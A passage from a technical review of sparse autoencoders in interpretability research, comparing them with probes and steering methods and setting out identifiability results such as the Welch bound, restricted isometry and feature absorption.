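Turning off a latent may also leave the output unchanged even though the model uses that latent. Suppose two latents each raise a later neuron's activation by 3, but the neuron's effect on the output stops growing once its activation reaches 3. Turning off only one latent doesn't change the output, but turning off both removes the neuron's whole effect. An experimenter who tests the latents one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

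In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) distinguishes this kind of redundancy from a backup that starts working only when the main part fails. Experimenters can find such a backup by turning off the main part and testing again. Researchers have found backups of this kind among the attention heads of language models. Mueller notes that they had not yet shown the first kind of redundancy in large language models, where several causes usually add up and each has a measurable effect.

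Testing latents in groups would solve the problem, but the number of tests grows quickly. With 160 active latents at one layer, a single token has 12,720 pairs to test. Mueller recommends using varied texts and turning latents on where they are inactive, as well as turning them off where they are active. In the example with two latents, turning on either one alone would reveal its effect.

Turning latents on has the opposite weakness because it can affect the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. The evidence for a latent is therefore much stronger if it passes both tests at naturally occurring values than if it passes only one.

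Ranking latents by their effect on the output can also miss those that matter mainly because they help activate other latents. Marks and colleagues had found a latent in Pythia-70M that helps the model continue numbered lists, but their circuit did not show how it arises. Mueller repeated the analysis, measuring effects on that latent's activation instead of on the model's next token. This revealed a chain of earlier latents, starting with those for particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. The original circuit had left out some of these latents, even though they help explain how the model recognises the pattern.

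### When researchers already know the concept

Researchers who know which concept they want to detect or change can use labelled examples instead of searching a dictionary. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reviews two large comparisons in which SAEs did worse than methods that use labelled examples.

Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players or happy tweets. Classifiers that used latents did no better than those that used Gemma-2-9B's activations directly. This was also true when the training data had few examples, unequal classes or wrong labels, where one might expect a dictionary to help most. Peng and colleagues point out that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a classifier has less to work with.

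How well SAEs appear to perform also depends on the baseline. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, some positive results for SAEs came from comparing them with ordinary classifiers that used only the activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary classifiers combine activations from the whole text, SAEs that did the same had a smaller apparent advantage.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result in 2025 when it tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Ordinary linear probes did better than probes that used only a few SAE latents, particularly on kinds of prompts absent from the training data. The team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority.

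The other comparison, *AxBench* (2025), covers both detection and steering. Steering means changing a model's replies so that they include a chosen concept. For example, a steered model might have to answer "where should I visit today?" and mention the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model rates each reply from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a reply rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. Prompting and fine-tuning beat SAEs at steering, and four simpler methods beat SAEs at detection.

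In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench understated how well SAEs can steer models. They matched latents to user-assigned tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate steering strength for each latent. SAEs then performed almost as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but still worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair because the model was trained to follow instructions.

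Their method uses labels, though, so it gives up one of the main advantages of unsupervised search. It also keeps only the 50 best matches between latents and tags. The results therefore show that some latents are good for steering, but not that a dictionary has a good latent for every concept a user might choose.

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests whether researchers can make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language, using 70 questions in each of 32 languages. The score combines the share of replies in the right language with how relevant the replies are to the question. In the best-performing method, researchers average the model's activations on texts in each language, then add the difference between the target and source averages to the activations as the model replies. In the SAE version, they compute this difference between latents instead and keep the reconstruction error.

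| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 84.5 |
| Neurons specific to a language | 80.1 |
| An instruction in English to use the language | 67.7 |
| Direction from a probe | 48.6 |
| Difference between average latents | 42.3 |

The SAE version scored 85.4 for Chinese but only 10.0 for Japanese, while the direct difference scored 97.6 and 84.6. The researchers suggest that the SAEs may lose information about language or may have been trained on too little text in some languages. Keeping the error preserves the rest of the activation, but it does not help with steering if some of the language information is in the error.

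The SAE may not account for the whole gap. Dictionaries were available for only five layers, and Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the selected settings used layer 20 for the direct difference and layer 25 for the SAE. The probe's low score shows that methods that use labels don't always steer well.

### Finding concepts that nobody specified

Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may be worse at acting on known concepts but argue that they are especially good at discovering unknown ones. A researcher who asks what makes people click on a headline, for example, doesn't know which concept to train a probe for.

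To answer this kind of question, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on vectors that represent whole texts, selected the latents that best predicted an outcome such as clicks, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for instance that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or asking a language model directly, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

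This is evidence that the latents are useful for studying texts, but not that they are faithful to a model. As an example of evidence for faithfulness, Peng and colleagues cite a study by Lindsey and colleagues, which used a close relative of SAEs to examine how a language model writes rhymes. The model ended the first line with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was already active when the model had finished the first line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme before starting the second. Intervention experiments confirmed this.

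An unreliable latent does less harm when researchers use it to find hypotheses than when they use it to detect or steer a concept. If a latent for headlines about protests misses some of them, a detector or steering method built on it will fail on those cases. A researcher who only wants to know whether protests attract clicks can label the headlines directly and test the hypothesis without the latent. Bricken and colleagues did something similar when they decoded the strings that activated their third base64 latent.

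Such tests can expose false discoveries, but they can't reveal concepts the search missed. If a dictionary has no latent for a concept, researchers have no hypothesis about it to test.

Distinguishing discovery from control also doesn't settle how useful SAEs are overall. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider problems with known concepts, such as steering, the most important ones. They leave open the possibility that better methods will make SAEs competitive on these problems.

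## When a search can be guaranteed to find the right concepts

Two searches of the same model can return different dictionaries that fit the activations equally well, in which case we cannot tell which is right by training better. A problem is identifiable if the data and the method's assumptions allow only one answer. Two dictionaries count as the same answer if they differ only in the order of the latents or the scale of their activations.

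### One activation, two readings

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the model uses three concepts. Their directions have length 1 and lie at 0, 60 and 120 degrees:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ 0.87)$$

Adding $d_1$ and $d_3$ gives exactly $d_2$. An activation of (0.5, 0.87) can therefore mean that concept 2 is present alone or that concepts 1 and 3 are present together. Even someone who knows all three directions can't tell which from the activation.

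A rule that prefers fewer active latents would choose concept 2, which is correct if the model never represents two concepts at once. If it sometimes does, the rule can fail to give an answer. For example, the activation (1.5, 0.87) equals both $d_1 + d_2$ and $2d_1 + d_3$, and each combination has two active latents. An L1 penalty would choose $d_1 + d_2$, because its strengths add up to 2 instead of 3, but $2d_1 + d_3$ could still be the correct one.

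Here the directions are known, and only the code has to be found. A search of a language model has to find the directions too, so *Stop Probing, Start Coding* defines identifiability separately for codes and dictionaries. A code is identifiable if a known dictionary allows only one sparse code for each activation, and a dictionary is identifiable if only one dictionary fits the whole set of activations. Finding the right dictionary is not enough to get the right codes. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* makes the same point about SAEs, which can produce the wrong codes even when they have the correct dictionary and reconstruct every activation exactly.

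### How much overlap a guarantee allows

Let $c$ be the largest overlap between any two directions in a dictionary, measured as cosine similarity without its sign. By a classical result, a code with $s$ active latents is the only code that sparse for its activation if

$$s < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

In the example, $c$ is 0.5 and the limit is 1.5, so the guarantee covers one active latent. It could not cover two, because two active latents produced a tie.

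To prove this, suppose two different codes, each with at most $s$ active latents, gave the same activation. Subtracting one from the other leaves at most $2s$ directions whose weighted sum is zero. Call the largest weight $w$. At most $2s - 1$ other directions have to cancel it, and each can contribute at most $cw$. So $w$ is at most $(2s-1)cw$, which is impossible if $s$ is below the limit.

Overlap can't be made as small as one likes. For $n$ directions in $d$ dimensions, with $n$ larger than $d$, the Welch bound gives the smallest possible value of $c$:

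$$c \ge \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}$$

Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data had 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions. By the bound, $c$ is at least 0.098, so the guarantee covers at most 5 active latents. Their dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions, so the guarantee covers at most 24 active latents, but researchers run such SAEs with 80 to 320.

Even these limits assume the best possible arrangement of directions. In the artificial data, a concept's average similarity to its nearest neighbour was about 0.36, so the guarantee covers only one active concept. TopK still recovered 99.9% of the directions with 20 concepts present on average. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it rules out every possible tie, including those between combinations of concepts that never occur in any text.

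A less strict rule comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. If the directions are random, the number of dimensions needed to recover $k$ active concepts out of $n$ grows roughly as $k \ln(n/k)$. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* gives about 920 dimensions. A linear decoder would need about 20,000, far more than the 4,096 of a typical language model. In the paper's experiments, recovery became reliable at about twice $k \ln(n/k)$. The table's figures for both dictionaries are calculated with that factor of two.

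| | 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions | 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible overlap | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Active latents with a guarantee | 5 | 24 |
| Active latents by the rule for random directions | 8 | About 190 |
| Active latents in use | 20 | 80 to 320 |

By the random rule, most codes in a Gemma dictionary could be unique at 80 or 160 active latents, but probably not at 320. The actual limit may be lower, because a trained dictionary is not random and related latents often have similar directions. TopK succeeded with 20 active concepts, although the rule allows only 8, which suggests that learning the directions can be easier than recovering each code. Training averages over many activations, so it may find the right directions even if many individual codes are wrong.

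### From codes to dictionaries

Without a limit on the number of active latents, no dictionary is identifiable. If $A$ is the true dictionary and $z$ the true code, then for any invertible matrix $M$,

$$Az = (AM)(M^{-1}z)$$

For any invertible matrix $M$, the dictionary $AM$ with codes $M^{-1}z$ reproduces every activation as well as $A$ does with codes $z$. Sparsity rules out most of these alternatives, since $M^{-1}z$ usually has many active entries. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* cites classical proofs that the dictionary is unique if the codes are sparse enough and the concepts occur in sufficiently varied combinations. The second condition fails if, for example, "red" and "square" always occur together.

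Even when the answer is unique, it may be hard to find. The researchers tested this on artificial data with 50 to 10,000 concepts. When they gave the true dictionary to sparse coding, the slower alternative to an encoder, its estimates of the concepts' strengths had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true strengths on combinations like those in training. When it also had to learn the dictionary, the correlation fell to about 0.3 at 10,000 concepts. Applying sparse coding to an SAE's own dictionary hardly helped, as in Choi and colleagues' tests of poor dictionaries. The main obstacle was therefore learning the directions, even though the problem had a solution.

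On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding with a learned dictionary averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for a probe on the original activations. This is a small gain in usefulness and provides little evidence of whether the method recovers the right concepts.

### Recovery when concepts are extremely rare

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simple sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovers the true concepts if they are extremely rare. The proof covers the case where concepts occur independently, each with the same probability. The SAE uses the same directions for its encoder and decoder, and has no thresholds or sparsity penalty.

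They first show that the true directions minimise the reconstruction error if the overlapping ones form opposite pairs or regular polygons. The codes can be wrong all the same. In one of their examples, three directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, and the concepts have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The cosine similarity between any two directions is −0.5, so the encoder subtracts half of the other two strengths from each:

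1. For the first latent, 0.7 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.3.
2. For the second, 0.5 − 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.
3. For the third, 0.3 − 0.35 − 0.25 = −0.3, which the ReLU sets to zero.

The code is (0.3, 0, 0), so it misses two of the three concepts. No search could have recovered all three. The directions add up to zero, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 give exactly the same activation as the original strengths. A better encoder could have found that sparser code, but the activation doesn't contain the information needed to recover the original.

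If at most one concept is present at a time, concepts don't interfere with each other and the code is exact. Cui and colleagues prove that the true dictionary becomes optimal as the probability of each concept approaches zero, and that it is the only optimal dictionary if the SAE has as many latents as there are concepts.

The theorem also requires that no two directions have a positive similarity. In $d$ dimensions, at most $2d$ directions can satisfy this, so in Gemma-2-2B the result covers at most 4,608 concepts, while superposition is supposed to allow many more. Cui and colleagues' experiment exceeded this limit, with 200 concepts in 20 dimensions. As the concepts became rarer, fewer of them activated the same latent, so rarity seems to help even where the proof does not apply.

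They conclude that complete separation is impossible at realistic levels of sparsity, but their proof supports this only for the simplified SAE. Ordinary SAEs have thresholds and a separate encoder, which can correct some of the interference.

*On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves recovery for a wider family of methods that includes transcoders and crosscoders, again under conditions on sparsity and dictionary size. Its guarantee applies to the global minimum of the loss, but training can stop at a local minimum, which is how Paulo and Belrose explain the differences between random seeds.

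### A guarantee that two runs agree

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines an SAE as nearly identifiable if independent runs with unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and almost the same codes. The definition does not require them to match the true concepts.

They first prove that some dictionaries do not allow this. A version of their construction contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.4, 1.4) equals both 1.4 × (1, 0) + 1.4 × (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6) + (0.6, 0.8). Two SAEs with this dictionary could therefore each reconstruct the activation exactly with two active latents, yet have no active latent in common. The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that trained SAEs learn them.

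Their positive result uses a condition from compressed sensing, the restricted isometry property:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

The restricted isometry property requires the dictionary $D$ to preserve the squared length of every sparse code $z$ to within a fraction $\delta$. If this holds for codes with up to $2s$ active latents and $\delta$ is below 1, two different codes with $s$ active latents can't give the same activation, because $D$ would have to map their difference to zero, which the property rules out. Checking every combination of latents is not feasible, so Nelson and colleagues require the property only for latents that are active on at least one of two observed tokens.

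Two SAEs then have nearly the same dictionary and codes if they also meet these conditions:

- They reconstruct almost every activation with a small error.
- Each latent is sometimes the only one that two tokens have in common, and no two latents always occur together.
- When a given set of latents is active, their strengths vary freely.

The researchers corrected the last condition after the paper was accepted. While formalising the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, with help from GPT-6 Astra, they found that the original condition was too weak.

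Two runs may agree without finding the true concepts, as absorption shows. A dictionary that correctly represents both "short" and "starts with S" violates the second condition, because two tokens that share the latent for "short" always share the letter latent too. An absorbing dictionary can satisfy the condition, because its letter latent is inactive on "short". Two runs could therefore be guaranteed to agree on the absorbing dictionary. Nelson and colleagues say they can't claim that they recover the true concepts or that the agreement will hold on other kinds of text.

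They tested three changes to TopK on Pythia-160M, adding them one after another. AbsTopK allows negative activations, so one latent can replace a pair with opposite directions. iSAE adds a penalty for dictionaries that distort lengths. iSAE-ME also replaces the one-step encoder with a five-step one. Each dictionary had 4,096 latents, with 40 active per token. The last column shows what share of the latents active in either run were active in both.

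| Design | Reconstruction error | Distortion of lengths | Similarity of directions | Agreement on active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

Each run has 40 active latents, so an agreement of 0.40 means that two runs share about 23 of them, and 0.63 means they share about 31. Allowing negative activations helped most. The penalty reduced distortion, as intended, but the runs then agreed less on which latents were active. The five-step encoder gave the best copies but the lowest agreement.

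On artificial data, the full method was almost perfectly consistent, but the concepts in that data could have negative strengths, which put TopK at a disadvantage. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training is the main remaining problem on real activations. The theorem also gives exact agreement only as the reconstruction error approaches zero, and none of the Pythia dictionaries had an error near zero.

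### What an optimal dictionary can contain

The proofs above rely on assumptions about the concepts or the codes. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) instead derives conditions that every dictionary at a local minimum of the loss must satisfy, whatever the data. The analysis covers reconstruction with an L1 penalty and an ideal encoder.

For two latents whose directions are at an angle $\theta$, one condition is that $-\cos\theta$ must lie within the range of

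$$\frac{z_2 - \bar z_2}{\lvert \min(z_2 - \bar z_2) \rvert} \quad \text{over tokens where } z_1 = 0$$

Here $\bar z_2$ is the second latent's average activation. The expression is −1 when that latent is off and rises with its activation.

Suppose latent 1 stands for "starts with S" and latent 2 for "short". Whenever latent 1 is off, latent 2 is also off, so the range contains only −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so both latents must have the same direction. A dictionary with separate directions for the two concepts and accurate codes therefore can't be optimal. This agrees with Chanin and colleagues' proof that training favors absorption, and it shows that even an ideal encoder would not prevent absorption.

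Two independent sparse concepts meet the condition at any angle, because each still takes its full range of values while the other is absent. Categories that exclude each other, such as "mammal" and "fish", are also stable at any angle if each is absent at least half the time. Stability means only that training would not move away from these concepts once it had reached them.

Dorrell also tested trained SAEs against his conditions. The SAEs met them on their training dataset but increasingly failed on datasets less like it. A dictionary that is optimal for one kind of text may not be optimal for another, so the choice of training text partly determines which latents the search returns.

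Very wide dictionaries avoid the problem of local minima. With $N$ activations and at least $N(N+1)/2$ latents, Dorrell can rewrite the ideal problem so that every local minimum is a global one. For 1,000 activations, that means at least 500,500 latents. But the optimal dictionary then splits its categories so finely that each group of activations pointing in exactly the same direction has its own latent, so the search would reliably produce little more than a list of the data.

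*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, an ICML 2026 paper, likewise traces merging, splitting and absorption to the objective itself, even with unlimited data. It also proves that recovering a concept's direction is different from recovering when the concept is active. With absorption, a letter latent can have the right direction but fail to activate on "short", while a latent with a frozen random direction can still detect a concept well. According to the paper, the two kinds of recovery coincide only under special conditions, such as when a single concept dominates the cases that activate a latent.

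*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) shows that SAEs can reconstruct their data almost perfectly while recovering almost none of its concepts. It describes 200 SAEs trained on artificial data with 256 concepts, some of them nested. Across all 200, only 215 of the 51,200 possible matches between latents and concepts occurred. The codes had about ten times as many active latents as there were concepts present, so they were far less sparse than recovery proofs assume.

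### Different concepts behind the same activations

So far the activation has been an exact sum of concepts. If concepts produce activations with some randomness, two accounts can fit the same data in more ways. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives an example with only two possible activations, $u$ and $v$, each occurring half the time.

| Account | Concepts | Effect on the activation |
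|---|---|---|
| A | Concept 1, present 75% of the time | $u$ in two thirds of cases, $v$ in one third |
| A | Concept 2, present 25% of the time | Always $v$ |
| B | Concept 3, present 50% of the time | Always $u$ |
| B | Concept 4, present 50% of the time | Always $v$ |

Under account A, $u$ occurs in 0.75 × 2/3 = 50% of cases, the same as under account B. But when the activation is $v$, concept 4 must be present under account B, while concepts 1 and 2 are equally likely under account A. More activations would not show which account is right, because both predict the same frequencies.

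Their main theorem gives a general way to find such ambiguities. Researchers list the changes to the concepts that are allowed by their assumptions about the concepts themselves, then list the changes allowed by their assumptions about how concepts produce activations. The concepts are identifiable if every change that appears on both lists is harmless, such as reordering the concepts.

For example, suppose activations are a linear mixture of concepts. Any invertible linear change to the concepts can then be offset by changing the mixture, which leaves the activations the same. If the concepts' strengths are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, rotating them also leaves their distribution the same. The original and rotated concepts then fit the activations equally well, so the concepts are not identifiable. If the strengths are independent but not normal, a rotation generally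 makes them dependent, so the concepts can be identified except for their order and scale.

The theorem shows which assumptions would be enough, but not whether a language model satisfies them. Squires and Ravikumar also point out that ambiguity matters in practice, because the same change to a concept can become a different change to the activations depending on which account the researcher uses. They cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who raise the broader problem in interpretability that several explanations can fit one network.

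### What other searches assume

Older methods often reach a unique answer more easily than SAEs because they rely on stronger assumptions. Suppose there are only two concepts, the ones at 0 and 60 degrees from the first example, and they vary independently and by the same amount.

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for directions at right angles to each other that capture as much variation as possible. It returns directions at 30 and 120 degrees, neither of which matches a concept. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose strengths vary independently, so it can recover both concepts if their strengths are not normally distributed. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which rebuilds activations from parts without using negative numbers, can also recover both concepts if each sometimes occurs alone.

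Clustering puts each activation in exactly one group. If there are two concepts, each either absent or present at a fixed strength, clustering finds four groups: neither concept, only the first, only the second, and both. A clustering is like a dictionary with only one active latent per token, so it needs a separate group for each combination of concepts. Twenty independent concepts have over a million combinations.

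When the concept at 120 degrees is added, PCA and standard ICA must miss at least one concept, because they can return at most two directions in a plane. Non-negative factorisation can't return $d_3$, because its first coordinate is negative. The eight combinations of concepts produce only seven distinct activations, so clustering can't distinguish concepts 1 and 3 together from concept 2 alone.

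| Method | Main assumption | Unique if | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Directions are at right angles. | Each direction has a different variance. | Overlapping concepts |
| ICA | Concepts vary independently. | At most one concept is normally distributed. | Correlated concepts and, in its standard form, any beyond the number of neurons |
| Non-negative factorisation | Nothing is negative. | Each concept sometimes occurs alone, and none is a mixture of others. | Concepts that lower a neuron's activation |
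| Clustering | Each activation belongs to one group. | The groups are distinct enough. | Concepts that combine |
| SAE with ideal training | Few concepts are present at once. | Codes are sparse and varied, with little overlap between directions. | Concepts that always occur together or imply one another |

None of these assumptions fits language particularly well. ICA requires independence, which doesn't suit topics and grammar, and ordinary non-negative factorisation can't be applied to the residual stream because it contains negative numbers. Sparsity seems more plausible. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* points to versions of ICA that allow more concepts than neurons, but they rely on independence instead of sparsity.

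The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* explains that SAE designs also differ in what they implicitly assume about how concepts are structured, and that these assumptions affect which concepts each design can recover. Agreement between methods with different assumptions would therefore be better evidence for a concept than agreement between two runs of the same method.

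### Training the model to be decomposable

Researchers can also train a language model whose activations are easier to decompose, instead of improving the search. In their survey, Barez and colleagues list several such approaches under interpretability by design, including training with sparse features, weights or attention.

This could make a dictionary unique, but a worst-case guarantee would severely limit superposition. With 160 active latents, the classical condition requires the largest overlap to be below 1/319, or about 0.003. By the Welch bound, a layer with 2,304 dimensions can have at most 2,357 such directions. Meeting the condition would mean removing nearly all superposition at that layer, or making the model much wider to represent the same number of concepts. Weaker conditions, such as the one for random directions, would allow more concepts but would not exclude every tie.

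Retraining also changes the model that researchers are studying. Suppose they retrain a model that uses the three directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and the new version uses only two, at right angles. The new version's codes are unique, but it has lost a concept or now represents it differently. A unique dictionary for the new version doesn't show which interpretation of the old activations was correct.

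This hardly matters to a developer who deploys the retrained model, because that is the model whose behaviour needs explaining. It is a problem when the retrained model is studied in place of another model, because similar answers from the two would be weak evidence that they work alike. For example, retraining could make a model refuse requests because they mention a demographic group rather than because they are toxic, without changing its test results.

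A model built for decomposition would still need intervention experiments, because the uniqueness proofs consider only activations. They can show that only one sparse description fits the activations, but later layers might still use something else, such as a sum of two concepts, and never use either concept separately.
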